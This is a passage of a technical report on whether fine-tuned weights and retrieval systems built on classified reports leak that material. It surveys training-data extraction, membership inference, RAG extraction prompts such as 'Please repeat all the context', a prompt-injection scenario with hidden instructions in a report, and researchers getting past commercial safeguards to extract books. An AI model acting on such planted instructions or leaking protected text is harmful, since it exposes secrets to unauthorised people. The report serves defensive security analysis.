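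Reinforcement learning is less direct. It rewards a model for good answers and adjusts its weights to make similar answers more likely. If the training tasks involve looking things up in the reports, the rewards depend on classified text, even though the model is never trained to predict that text word for word.

Distillation means training one model, often a smaller and cheaper one, on the answers of another. Suppose the laboratory's model uses retrieval to write 20,000 answers of 100 words each, and engineers train a small model on them. The large model's hash stays the same, but the small model has trained on two million words derived from Secret reports, a fifth of the length of the document store.

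Compressing the model can make its weights depend on classified information if engineers use the reports to do it. Reducing each weight from 16 bits to 4 would cut the fictional model's file from 140 gigabytes to 35. Some methods run sample text through the model to find out which weights matter most, then choose how to round the numbers accordingly. If this calibration text were 128 passages of 200 words each from the reports, the compressed file could carry at most what those passages contain, about 154 kilobytes, and probably far less. Calibrating with public text avoids the problem and lets someone outside repeat the compression and compare hashes.

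Choosing between finished models can also pass on information, though here the limit is small and exact. Suppose the developer offers eight versions, and the laboratory tests them on questions about its reports and tells the developer which did best. The developer receives one of eight possible messages, which can carry at most

log₂(8) = 3 bits.

The message carries less information if the developer can guess the winner. If one version had a 90% chance of winning and the other seven shared the remainder equally, the message would carry about 0.75 bits on average. All eight files keep their original hashes, because the information is in the choice of version. That information enters new weights only if the developer builds its next model on the winner.

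As plain text, the sentence "Pump 14 lost pressure after the gasket hardened." takes up 384 bits. Someone would have to rig 128 such choices to spell it out. More detailed feedback raises the limit. If the laboratory also reported each version's score on a 1,000-question test, each score could carry about 10 bits, and the eight scores together about 80.

Even a few bits can matter, because classification depends on what information reveals, not how much there is. If the developer knew that one version had been trained mainly on crane manuals, the laboratory's choice of that version would suggest that the laboratory's reports were about cranes. A laboratory worried about this could keep its choice secret or test the versions on unclassified questions instead.

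### Detecting training on retrieved documents

A laboratory that runs a model on a vendor's servers usually can't hash the weights itself, and it may have only the vendor's promise that nobody trains on its documents. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether a customer could detect a broken promise from the model's behaviour. The experiments used reinforcement learning on saved exchanges, each consisting of a retrieved document, a question, an answer and a user's rating. A compliant provider trained on the question, answer and rating, while a violating provider also included the document.

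The customer plants a "canary" by adding a random marker to a document. The question then asks the model to insert an odd string, such as eleven meaningless capital letters, if the document contains that marker. The customer also tends to rate answers slightly higher when they include the string. If the provider trains on the documents, the model may learn a faint association between the marker and the string. Later, the customer gives the model new documents with and without the marker and calculates

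*s* = average of [log *p*(string | document with marker) − log *p*(string | document without marker)],

where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the string at a fixed place in its answer. A value of *s* above zero is evidence that the provider trained on the documents.

For each of two tasks, answering questions and summarising meetings, Chen and colleagues trained 50 models under the compliant arrangement and 50 under the violating one, with canaries in 1% of the examples. They set the threshold so that 10% of the compliant models would raise a false alarm. At that threshold, the test caught 67% of the violating models on question answering, with a wide interval of 33% to 77%, and 60% on summaries. The effect on any one answer was small. On question answering, *s* averaged about 0.08, so the marker made the string only roughly 8% more likely.

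Chen and colleagues also tried the more familiar test of planting a random string in the documents and checking whether the trained model assigned it a higher probability. That test did no better than chance. Reinforcement learning apparently left little of the documents' exact wording in the weights, which is mildly encouraging for a laboratory. But the models (Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B) were small and trained only briefly, on short answers. A larger model rewarded many times for stating correct facts about Pump 14 might well retain them.

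The test can warn of a violation but can't rule one out, because it missed at least a third of the violating models. Its warnings are also unreliable when violations are rare. If one provider in a hundred broke its promise, only about 6% of warnings would be correct at the rates measured for question answering. The signal weakened when canaries made up 0.5% of the training examples and nearly disappeared at 0.1%, and a real provider might filter many of them out. The test also needs the model's token probabilities, which some services don't offer, or many repeated queries. It can't identify which documents the provider used.

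For classified work, the definition of compliance is a more basic problem, because the compliant provider still trained on answers that drew on the documents. A commercial contract that protects only the documents may allow this, but a laboratory would have to treat an answer that paraphrases a Secret report as Secret. A vendor could therefore pass the canary test honestly and still have trained its model on classified information.

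### When a laboratory can check the claim

A laboratory can properly check that its weights stayed unclassified only if it prepares before the model reads its first classified report. It needs to record the date and the SHA-256 hash of the developer's file where the system's operators can't alter them. It also needs the developer's assurance about the original training data. If engineers convert or compress the file, they should use public calibration text and record the software and settings so that an outsider can reproduce the result.

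While the system is running, the laboratory has to control what information gets back to anyone who trains models, including another team in the same building. This information includes conversations, ratings, answers and test scores. The laboratory could allow some of it, such as a choice between eight versions, if it recorded the choice and a classification official had judged what the choice might reveal.

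At the end, someone other than the operators should list every file proposed for release and compare each with its recorded hash. A file that doesn't match isn't necessarily classified, since a harmless conversion may have changed it, but the laboratory can no longer rely on the simple argument for releasing it. If anyone has trained the model on material from the classified side, the laboratory has to find out what an attacker could recover from the weights.

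## What attackers can recover from fine-tuned weights

Suppose the fictional laboratory trains an adapter on its 10,000 reports. Apart from random starting values and the engineers' settings, everything that distinguishes the finished file from an untrained one comes from the reports, which is the basic reason to treat fine-tuned weights as carrying their training data. A stronger reason is that, in experiments, models sometimes reproduce training passages too long and specific to be coincidence. If such a passage wasn't in the model's input, it must have come from the weights.

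What an attacker can recover depends partly on their access to the model. Someone who has the weights, whether stolen or released by the laboratory, can query the model without limit, read the probability it gives each token and inspect its intermediate calculations. A user of the laboratory's chat service usually sees only the answers.

### Getting the model to repeat training text

Carlini and colleagues set the pattern for extraction research in 2021 by generating a large amount of text with GPT-2 and picking out the passages most likely to come from its training data. They later found that larger models memorise more, and that a passage is easier to extract when it is repeated in the training data or when the prompt includes more of the original text.

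*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) tested this on models fine-tuned with LoRA adapters. The training set contained 14,500 ordinary emails from the energy company Enron and 2,000 emails with phone numbers, some repeated up to five times. The simulated attacker knew the text before each phone number and took the model's most probable continuation. The table shows how often each model produced the exact phone number, by the number of copies of the email in the training set.

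| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

Some of these numbers may already have been in the base models, because the Enron emails have long been public. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, obtained Enron contact details from older models that had never been fine-tuned on them. But the steep rise with repetition indicates that fine-tuning added a great deal. Like a phone number, a pressure reading in a maintenance report is short, specific and preceded by fairly predictable words. An outsider wouldn't have the preceding text, but could guess some of it if the reports followed a template.

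An attacker can also succeed without knowing any of the training text. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned models on 5,040 question-and-answer pairs, mostly about mathematics. They then asked the models for questions on about 400 topics and collected an average of 100 responses per topic, using only the text the models produced. Qwen2.5-14B reproduced 2.38% of its training questions (roughly 120) almost word for word, and Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1.90% of a different set. A few of these matches may be coincidence, since mathematics questions often resemble one another.

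The rates rose to 8.84% and 5.85% when the attacker had planted 50 specially written examples in the training data. The best filter Furukawa and Oprea tried missed most of them. At a laboratory, someone who could add reports to the training set but had no permission to read the others might make them easier to extract.

The longest extractions come from books in models' original training data. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models with downloadable weights, as they describe in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly:

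*p* = *p*(token 1) × *p*(token 2) × … × *p*(token 50),

where each probability takes the preceding text into account. Even if the model gave every correct token a 90% chance, *p* would be only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%. By that measure most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely. From the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

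Popular books are copied and quoted all over the internet, while the laboratory's reports do not appear there at all. But the laboratory would train on its reports last and go through them several times. The book results therefore show that weights can store very long texts, but they do not provide a rate for the laboratory's own model.

### Checking whether a document was in the training set

Membership inference starts from a document the attacker already has, or has made up, and tests whether the model trained on it. The simplest tests use the loss, since models usually predict their training text better than other text. An ordinary sentence can also have a low loss because it is easy to predict, so a better test subtracts the loss under the fine-tuned model from the loss under the public base model:

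score(*x*) = loss of base model on *x* − loss of fine-tuned model on *x*.

For the word "hardened" in the earlier example about Pump 14, the loss fell from 3.9 to 0.5 during training, which gives a score of 3.4. The score is near zero for a sentence that both models predict well.

*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a document was in the training data, on models fine-tuned with LoRA adapters. It assumed that the attacker had both the base and the fine-tuned weights. For Llama-2, the best attacks reached an AUC of 0.775 on medical exam questions, 0.765 on news articles and 0.721 on chatbot conversations. An AUC of 0.775 means that a random training document scores higher than a random outside document 77.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The attacks would still often be wrong about a single document.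 Using the base model for comparison consistently strengthened them. An earlier study concluded that LoRA fine-tuning resisted membership inference, but it tested only one attack.

Membership inference is often possible where extraction is not. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports some experiments in which the membership test scored 0.97 out of 1 on models from which the researchers could extract no training passages.

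Confirming the contents of a secret document can be damaging in itself. A foreign service that has obtained a report of doubtful origin could use the laboratory's model to judge whether the report is genuine. It could also write the same sentence about each of the plant's pumps and see which version the model assigns the highest probability. In the Enron experiment, the probability a model assigned to its own answer predicted well whether the phone number was right (AUC of about 0.91 for both models), so an attacker could use that probability to judge which guesses to trust.

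### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its public base

Many base models are public, so an attacker who has the fine-tuned weights can subtract the base weights from them and study what training changed. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin et al., 2025) uses this difference to look for substitute training data. The method searches a large public collection for texts that, used together as training data, would move the base model's weights toward the fine-tuned weights.

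For a version of GPT-2 trained to sort news articles, a new model trained on the texts the attack selected reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for random texts and 88% for the real training data. The attack recovered much of the training data's effect on accuracy, but it didn't recover the documents themselves, because it can only choose from text the attacker already has. In tests on Llama models trained on web pages, the selected texts were hardly closer in meaning to the real data than random ones were. If a model were fine-tuned on secret reports with no public equivalent, this attack would probably produce a model with some of the same skills but few of the same facts.

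The subject of the training data is easier to recover. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran each base model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 unrelated web texts. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text, over the first few tokens. When they translated that difference into words, they got terms from the fine-tuning subject. When they added it to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its training data, even in response to unrelated requests such as one for a joke about a barista.

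Researchers tested 33 models, each trained on a narrow subject such as invented facts about baking cakes. An AI agent given the test results identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with ten times as many questions. Specific details were harder to identify. The agent with the test results identified them well for 30% of the models, and the chat-only agent for 1%. Broad training, such as turning a base model into a chatbot, left few traces or none, but training a model only on maintenance reports from one plant would be narrow.

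Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of these traces. When there was as much unrelated text as training data, the agent generally failed. For the laboratory, that would mean adding about 60 megabytes of public text, which would take little effort. However, two of the three models in this test still learned most of the invented facts. Mixing can therefore hide the subject of the training from this kind of inspection while leaving the facts in the weights.

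*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) found that an attacker may not need the weights to identify the subject of the fine-tuning data. Rane trained 36 adapters on 18 public datasets in five fields, such as medicine and computer code, and asked each model neutral questions, such as what its morning routine was. Using the answers alone, a classifier identified the right field 64% of the time for adapters whose datasets were left out of its training, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was 61% using activations and 42% using simple statistics about the weights, though the last result is too uncertain to rule out chance.

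The classifier did much better when it had already seen another adapter trained on the same dataset. It then identified the dataset from the weights every time, even when the two adapters had trained on largely different samples. An attacker with some leaked reports might be able to train an adapter on them and check whether the laboratory's adapter was trained on the same collection.

Other work recovers finer properties of the data. *W2T* (2026) used only an adapter's weights to predict attributes of its training examples, such as facial features in photographs. *WARP* (2026) estimated the proportions of different kinds of data in a model's training mix. If the share of reports about cranes were itself sensitive, the laboratory would have to consider this kind of leak even if nobody could extract a sentence. Concealing the choice of base model may not help much, because *Recovering the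 Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) describes an attack that reconstructs an unknown base model from several LoRA fine-tunes of it.

### How much an adapter can hold

Another approach is to ask how much information the file has room for. In their study of memorisation, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured this by training models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a list of 2,048, so it carried

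64 × log₂(2,048) = 64 × 11 = 704 bits.

"How Much Do Language Models Memorize?" (Morris et al., 2025) measures how much data a model's weights can store by training models on random sequences. Each sequence is 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so without a model that has learned something about it, it can't be compressed below 704 bits on average. If a compression program that uses the trained model's predictions needs only 100 bits, the model must have stored the other 604. As the datasets grew, the total stored by models similar to GPT-2 levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

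An adapter with 50 million weights, slightly larger than the one described earlier, could on that basis hold

50,000,000 × 3.6 = 180,000,000 bits, or about 22 megabytes.

The 10,000 reports take up 60 megabytes as plain text. A strong language model can compress English to roughly one bit per character, which would shrink them to about 8 megabytes. In theory, the adapter could hold the whole document store almost three times over.

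The figure of 22 megabytes is an upper estimate of what the adapter actually holds. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained for a million steps on data that could only be memorised, whereas the laboratory's training would take about 300 steps, and much of what the adapter learned would be common to many reports, such as their layout and vocabulary. An adapter of this size could in principle hold more than 22 megabytes, because ordinary training doesn't find the most efficient way to store data, so the measured figure is a lower bound on the true capacity. The only hard limit is the size of the file, which is 100 megabytes for 50 million weights of two bytes each.

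The figure of 3.6 bits also comes from whole models trained from scratch, whereas an adapter can act only through a frozen base model. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, have since measured adapters directly and found that they store 2.0 to 3.4 bits per weight, depending mainly on the adapter's size and which parts of the model it modified. At that rate, the laboratory's adapter would hold between 12 and 21 megabytes, still more than the compressed reports. The largest base model they tested had 1.5 billion weights, so applying the result to a 70-billion-weight model is an extrapolation.

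Tan and colleagues also planted secrets in ordinary training data and measured how much of them the adapter stored after three passes over the data. The secrets included random eight-digit identifiers, each worth 26.4 bits. The adapter stored an average of 4.5 bits of an identifier that appeared in one training example, 18.9 bits of one that appeared in four, and 23.8 bits of one that appeared in sixteen. Storing 4.5 bits reduces about 90 million possibilities to the equivalent of 4 million, and storing 18.9 bits reduces them to fewer than 200. An attacker who fails to extract an identifier that appeared in four examples might therefore still have few possibilities left to guess.

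Reinforcement learning stored none of these secrets, because the model almost never produced the right identifier by chance and so never received a reward for it. It did store information about answers that the model already gave fairly often. On a set of 2,000 addition problems, it stored about 57 bits specific to the training examples, compared with 193 for ordinary fine-tuning.

A fully fine-tuned model's capacity is too high to rule out that it memorized the reports. At 3.6 bits per weight, 70 billion weights could hold 31 gigabytes, about 4,000 times the size of the compressed reports, though the base model's earlier training would already occupy much of that. Compressing the model lowers its capacity, but not enough to rule out memorization. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that models reduced to four bits per weight could hold only 0.7 bits of knowledge per weight, which is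 still 6 gigabytes for 70 billion weights.

The laboratory could instead make the adapter very small. An adapter with one million weights, each holding 3.6 bits, would have room for 450 kilobytes, less than 6% of the size of the compressed reports. This would prevent anyone from recovering the whole store, but it wouldn't protect any particular fact, since the sentence about Pump 14 needs only 48 bytes as plain text.

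### Defences

Removing duplicates from the training data is the easiest defence. In the Enron experiment, cutting the copies of an email from five to one reduced successful extractions by about half, but at least a third of the phone numbers that appeared only once were still extracted. Software also finds identical passages far more easily than the same fact in different words, so if 50 reports each describe the fault in Pump 14 differently, deduplication will probably leave all 50.

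Output filters check a model's answers and block those that contain protected text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested similar commercial safeguards on four models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get round the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1 first, while the other two models complied with a plain request. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less, and all four models have since had successors. The safeguards clearly mattered for GPT-4.1, which stopped after the first chapter, but such safeguards don't protect the text from an attacker who has the weights.

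Developers can also steer a model's internal calculations away from memorised text, as *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes. In the attacks where this helped, it cut the success rate by roughly half to two thirds, in one case from 18.5% to 9.2%. That reduction is useful in a chat service but wouldn't justify releasing the weights.

Differential privacy is the only one of these defences that comes with a mathematical guarantee. During training, the software limits the size of each document's gradient and adds random noise to the total before every update, so that no single document can have much effect. Let *M* be the training procedure, and let *D* and *D′* be two document stores that differ by one report. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible finished models,

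Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

A small ε means the finished model would probably have turned out much the same without the report. The other term, δ, is a very small allowance for cases in which the guarantee fails. With ε = 2 and δ close to zero, seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds that the report was in the training set by at most e², or about 7.4. An attacker who began 50% sure the report was included could end up at most about 88% sure.

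This guarantee covers one document, and a secret may appear in many. To work out the guarantee for a fact repeated in 50 reports, compare the store that has all 50 with a store that has none of them, removing one report at a time. Each removal can change the probabilities by a factor of e², so after 50 removals the factor is

(e²)⁵⁰ = e¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁴³.

The allowance δ also grows and soon exceeds 1. Because probabilities cannot exceed 1, every model then satisfies the inequality, including one that recites the fact whenever asked. The training may still have protected the fact to some degree, but the guarantee is no longer evidence that it did. To get ε = 2 for the fact as a whole, the laboratory would need ε = 0.04 for each report, and the extra noise would probably make the adapter much less useful.

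The laboratory could treat all reports about Pump 14 as a single unit and limit their combined effect. But it would need to know in advance which reports share a secret, and a report on a pump may also mention a valve, a supplier and a date, so it could belong to several units. Differential privacy is also designed to let a model learn patterns common to the whole dataset. It therefore does not protect a classified fact that thousands of reports reveal together, such as how many weeks a year the plant stands idle, which is the kind of fact the rule on compilation is meant to cover.

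Ran and colleagues tested differential privacy as a defense against membership inference and concluded that it didn't reduce the risk while keeping the model useful. They got better results from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, and from leaving certain layers out of the fine-tuning, but neither method guarantees protection.

### Whether "hard to extract" can mean "absent"

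The nuclear regulation asks whether a file "contains or reveals" classified information, which failed attempts at extraction can't easily rule out.

Part of the difficulty is statistical. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* includes a test on 145 passages in which the model, even without protection, never completed a passage exactly in eight attempts. With 95% confidence, no successes in 145 independent trials is compatible with a true rate as high as

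1 − 0.025^(1/145) ≈ 2.5%.

That would mean up to 1,250 of the 50,000 passages in the laboratory's store could be extractable. But the laboratory has the passages, so it could remove this doubt by testing all of them.

Counting only exact matches is a more serious problem. In the same test, the unprotected model's best attempt matched at least half of the tokens for 54% of the passages, but a tester who counted only exact matches would have reported none. Such a tester would also miss a model that gave the right pump number in a new sentence. A thorough test would have to question the model about the facts in the reports and compare its answers with the base model's, because the base model might guess some of them from general engineering knowledge.

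Even a thorough test covers only the attacks known at the time. Researchers believed that LoRA adapters resisted membership inference until Ran and colleagues compared the adapters with their base models. A laboratory can't recall weights it has released, and Restricted Data has no expiry date, so the weights would have to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet.

It is reasonable to argue that the difficulty of extracting information from weights should affect whether they are classified. Governments already send encrypted classified messages over public networks, accepting that a signal can contain secret information and still be safe for anyone to intercept. A rule that ignored difficulty altogether would be hard to apply to anything. But an encrypted message is protected by a secret key that the sender keeps, and cryptographers can estimate how much computation it would take to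 read the message without it. Fine-tuned weights have no such key, the model is meant to output what it has learned, and nobody can yet calculate the minimum effort needed to obtain a particular fact from it.

Copyright courts have considered a similar question. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court held that memorised song lyrics in a model's weights could be an infringing copy. The ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues described it in January 2026. In the two American cases they discuss, the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. Cooper and colleagues argue that a copy inside a model may matter legally even if extracting it is impractical. These rulings don't bind a classification official, but the German approach is close to a strict reading of "contains".

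A laboratory could apply that strict reading without attacking the model. Using the method of Tan and colleagues, it could set aside some reports before training, then measure how much better the adapter compresses the training reports than those set aside. Any clear difference would mean that the weights hold information specific to the training reports, whether or not anyone could extract it. Most useful fine-tuned models would probably fail this test. A more lenient reading, based on "reveals", would let some of them pass, but an official would first have to decide how much effort the rule should assume an attacker will make.

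## What attackers can recover through a retrieval system's answers

An attacker can extract a report from a retrieval system without attacking the model's weights, because the software copies the report's text into the model's input. The attacker needs only an account and a question that retrieves the right passages. A laboratory could prove that its weights match the developer's public file and still leak its documents through the answers. On a classified network, the attacker would have to be an insider or someone using an insider's account.

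### Copying documents out of the store

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran one of the early experiments in *The Good and The Bad*. They built one retrieval system on 500,000 Enron emails and another on 200,000 doctor-patient conversations, then questioned each as an ordinary user who could see only the answers. Each attack prompt combined text to steer the search with a command to copy the retrieved text, usually "Please repeat all the context".

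To retrieve whatever documents they could, the researchers used random text from the web as search text. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 250 such prompts retrieved 452 different emails, and 116 of the prompts made the model copy at least 20 tokens word for word. To find specific information, the researchers used words likely to come just before it, such as "My phone number is". In tests on the emails, 250 of these prompts extracted between 107 and 256 pieces of personal information, depending on the model.

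The 452 emails were less than 0.1% of the store, mainly because each prompt retrieved only two. Newer attacks plan a long series of questions to cover as much of a store as possible. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, measured

coverage = number of different documents retrieved over all questions / number of documents in the store.

The attack software builds a graph of the things mentioned in the answers and looks for gaps in it. If the answers have described repairs to Pumps 14 and 22 but not Pump 31, the next question might be about repairing Pump 31. The questions look like ordinary work, and the attacker needs to know only the general topic of the store. Across four stores and four models, 1,000 questions reached an average coverage of 66.8%, and 84.4% in the best case.

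Yao and colleagues also proved that an ideal attacker, who always asks the question expected to retrieve the most new documents, has an expected coverage of at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best possible strategy would achieve with the same number of questions. A real attacker can't see which documents the system retrieves, so the software estimates the gain from how much its graph grows.

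Coverage overstates what the attacker learns, since an answer may use one sentence of a retrieved document and ignore the rest. A better indication is that the researchers used the recovered text to build a substitute system, whose answers had a similarity of up to 0.699 to the original's. The result also depends on the size of the store. The fictional laboratory has 50,000 passages and retrieves five per question, so 1,000 questions could cover at most

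(1,000 × 5) / 50,000 = 10%.

Covering the whole store would take at least 10,000 questions. That is 500 working days for an engineer who asks 20 questions a day, but only about 14 hours for a script that asks one every five seconds. Limiting how fast people can ask questions would therefore slow down someone who wants the whole store, but would not hinder someone who wants only the report on Pump 14.

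### Defences that look for suspicious questions or answers

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks and four defences on the same four datasets. One defence used a language model to reject questions that looked like extraction attempts. It blocked most of the attacks that told the model to copy text, but failed against IKEA, in which the attacker asks natural questions about the subject and collects the facts from paraphrased answers.

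Another defence refused to retrieve passages whose similarity to the question fell below a threshold. This gave the strongest protection overall, because many attacks use odd text that doesn't closely resemble anything in the store. The threshold cut the rate at which DGEA, the most productive standard attack without this defence, retrieved new items rather than repeats from 60.9% to 24.0%. IKEA then became the most productive attack, at 31.3%. Raising the threshold to 0.5 or above stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also made ordinary searches miss many relevant documents.

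The other two defences were instructions to the model, one not to reveal private text and the other to summarise it instead of copying it. Summaries reduced copying in every attack Qi and colleagues tried. In the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, they cut leakage by about half when the attacker would take any private text, but gave little protection when the attacker wanted something specific. On the emails, summarising slightly increased the amount of personal information that leaked, probably because a good summary keeps the important facts. This is a serious weakness for classified documents, because a secret fact about Pump 14 is still classified when reworded.

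In *Privacy-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the model's choice of each token, with more noise where the model was less certain. This reduced the number of prompts that produced verbatim text by 4% to 52%, depending on the data and the model. Stronger noise could stop the copying completely but made the answers unusable. The method produces a differential privacy figure for each answer, but it covers only some of the tokens and isn't a worst-case guarantee.

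Most of the models in these tests are now old, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones. Better models won't necessarily leak less. Qi and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini copied retrieved text more faithfully than two smaller open models, apparently because they followed instructions better. *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) showed that a supplier can also tamper with a model so that it leaks retrieved text. A matching hash would not reveal this if the supplier's original file was already tampered with.

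### Finding out what the store contains

An attacker may use the system's answers only to infer whether a particular report is in the store. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes this attack as membership inference. One method blanks out words in a copy of the report and asks the system to fill them in. If the system completes "Pump 14 lost pressure after the gasket ____" and 20 similar sentences much more accurately than the base model does without retrieval, it has probably retrieved the report.

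Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems via Knowledge Asymmetry Exploitation*, object that such attacks are impractical because the attacker needs an exact copy of the document. The objection is fair for most private data, but a foreign service with a stolen report of doubtful origin would have that copy. Other attacks need less than an exact copy. In one that Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the attacker asks questions the system can answer only if the document is present.

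A retrieval system's answer mixes facts from the store with the model's general knowledge. To tell them apart, Chen, Wang and colleagues put the same question to the retrieval system and to an ordinary model, then compared the answers sentence by sentence. A sentence with no close match in the ordinary model's answer probably came from the store. A small classifier trained on these comparisons identified over 91% of the private sentences when the store covered one subject, and 83% when it covered several. An attacker who doesn't know the plant could use this method to separate real details about its pumps from textbook engineering.

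Xu and colleagues point out that studies measure leakage in incompatible ways, so nobody can rank these attacks by severity. The same problem affects comparisons with fine-tuning. Yao's 66.8% is a share of documents retrieved, while the Enron experiment on fine-tuned models counted exact phone numbers, so we can't tell from these figures which method leaks more.

### Checking permissions before the search

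Everything so far assumes that the system will retrieve any document for anyone. If it retrieves only documents that the user is allowed to read, even a perfect extraction attack recovers nothing the user couldn't have requested openly.

To set this up, the laboratory first labels each report with its level, its categories and the group of people who need it. When the software cuts the report into five passages, it copies the labels to each of them. An engineer then logs in, and the system looks up the engineer's permissions in a directory that neither the engineer nor the model can change. The software searches only the 15,000 passages that this engineer may read, so the answer depends only on

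the question + the permitted passages + the unchanged model.

If the laboratory deleted the 7,000 reports that the engineer may not read, the answers would stay the same. This protects the reports much better than relying on a model to withhold them, because no wording of the question can extract them. The protection holds only if the system's other components are also free of information from those reports. Bodea and colleagues warn that an embedding model can memorise its training data, so a laboratory shouldn't train one on restricted reports and then use it for everyone.

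Some systems search first and filter afterwards. The software ranks all 50,000 passages, takes the best five and then removes any that the engineer isn't allowed to see. If it removes them before the model reads anything, their text can't appear in the answer, but two problems remain.

One is that the engineer loses useful results. With permission for 30% of the passages, and assuming that permission has nothing to do with relevance, the engineer would keep an average of 1.5 passages out of five. The chance of keeping none would be

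0.7⁵ ≈ 17%,

even when the store contained relevant passages that the engineer was allowed to read. The software can fetch more candidates to make up the shortfall, but that takes longer and may still not find enough.

The other problem is that missing results reveal information. If the engineer asks about gasket failures in Pump 14 and gets two passages instead of the usual five, three restricted passages evidently ranked among the best matches. By repeating the question for every pump, the engineer could work out which ones the restricted reports discuss. If the software looks for replacements, the longer delay could reveal the same thing. Filtering before the search avoids this because the search never ranks the restricted passages.

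Filtering after the model has read the passages is weaker still. The laboratory could instruct the model to withhold whatever the user isn't cleared for, but *SD-RAG* (2026), a proposal for controlling what retrieval systems disclose, notes that models can't reliably separate instructions from data. A user's question might therefore override the laboratory's instruction. Software could also scan the finished answer for restricted text, but it would miss many paraphrases.

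Filtering before the search depends on correct labels, so a Top Secret report labelled Secret would reach users without Top Secret clearance. Systems that follow links between documents also have to check permissions at every link, and Xu and colleagues cite one defence built to do this. Even with filtering, a permitted user can collect thousands of reports, which may matter if officials have classified the compilation at a higher level than the individual reports. Two users with different permissions can also pool their answers, as they could with paper files.

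Someone with few permissions could write a report that people with more permissions will retrieve, and hide instructions in it, such as telling the model to copy any Top Secret passage in the same input into a shared summary. The permission check wouldn't prevent this, because the reader is allowed to see both documents. The laboratory could limit the damage by marking each output with the highest classification of anything the model had read and preventing the model from sending it anywhere less restricted.

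Research on these controls is thin. Bodea and colleagues rated ways of protecting retrieval systems on scales from 0 to 1, and gave access control for stored documents 0.65 for relevance but only 0.17 for maturity. They found that most proposals aimed to remove personal details from documents, with much less work on keeping internal users away from files they shouldn't see. Only two of the 56 defences that Xu and colleagues reviewed dealt with attacks spread over many questions. But these figures describe published research, and ordinary databases have checked permissions for decades. A laboratory can use that experience for the filter, even if little research exists to guide the rest of the system.

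### Why one set of weights can't serve two levels of access

With fine-tuning, the software has no separate passages to filter, because all 10,000 reports have influenced the same weights. The laboratory could tell the model who is asking and train it to answer accordingly, but the weights would still contain the information it withheld. Someone could get around this training with a clever question, or remove it with further training if they had the weights.

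Adding retrieval to a fine-tuned model may hide some of the training data it has memorized. Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-Neo-1.3B, whose original training data included the Enron emails, by giving it the first 100 tokens of 1,000 training texts. Without retrieval, it closely reproduced the continuation of 213 of them. When the system also retrieved unrelated documents, the number fell to between 33 and 70, depending on the document store. With random characters in place of the documents, the number was 211, so the longer input alone didn't explain the drop. The model seems to have relied on the retrieved text instead of what it had memorized.

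The finding is useful for a chat service, but it doesn't create separate permissions, because the emails were still in the weights and anyone with the weights file could run the model without retrieval. One of the stores also held emails with personal details, and the attacks extracted 65 phone numbers from that store, compared with 27 from the model without retrieval. The model was small and is now old, so the size of the effect may differ today.

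The practical way to separate users is to train a separate model or adapter for each compartment, a group of documents that requires its own permission. If the laboratory sorted its reports into 12 compartments, 12 adapters of 84 megabytes each would take up about one gigabyte, while 12 fully fine-tuned models would take up 1.68 terabytes. Before answering, the software would load only the adapters the user was allowed to use. This is also a permission check before the model runs, but it applies to whole compartments instead of single reports.

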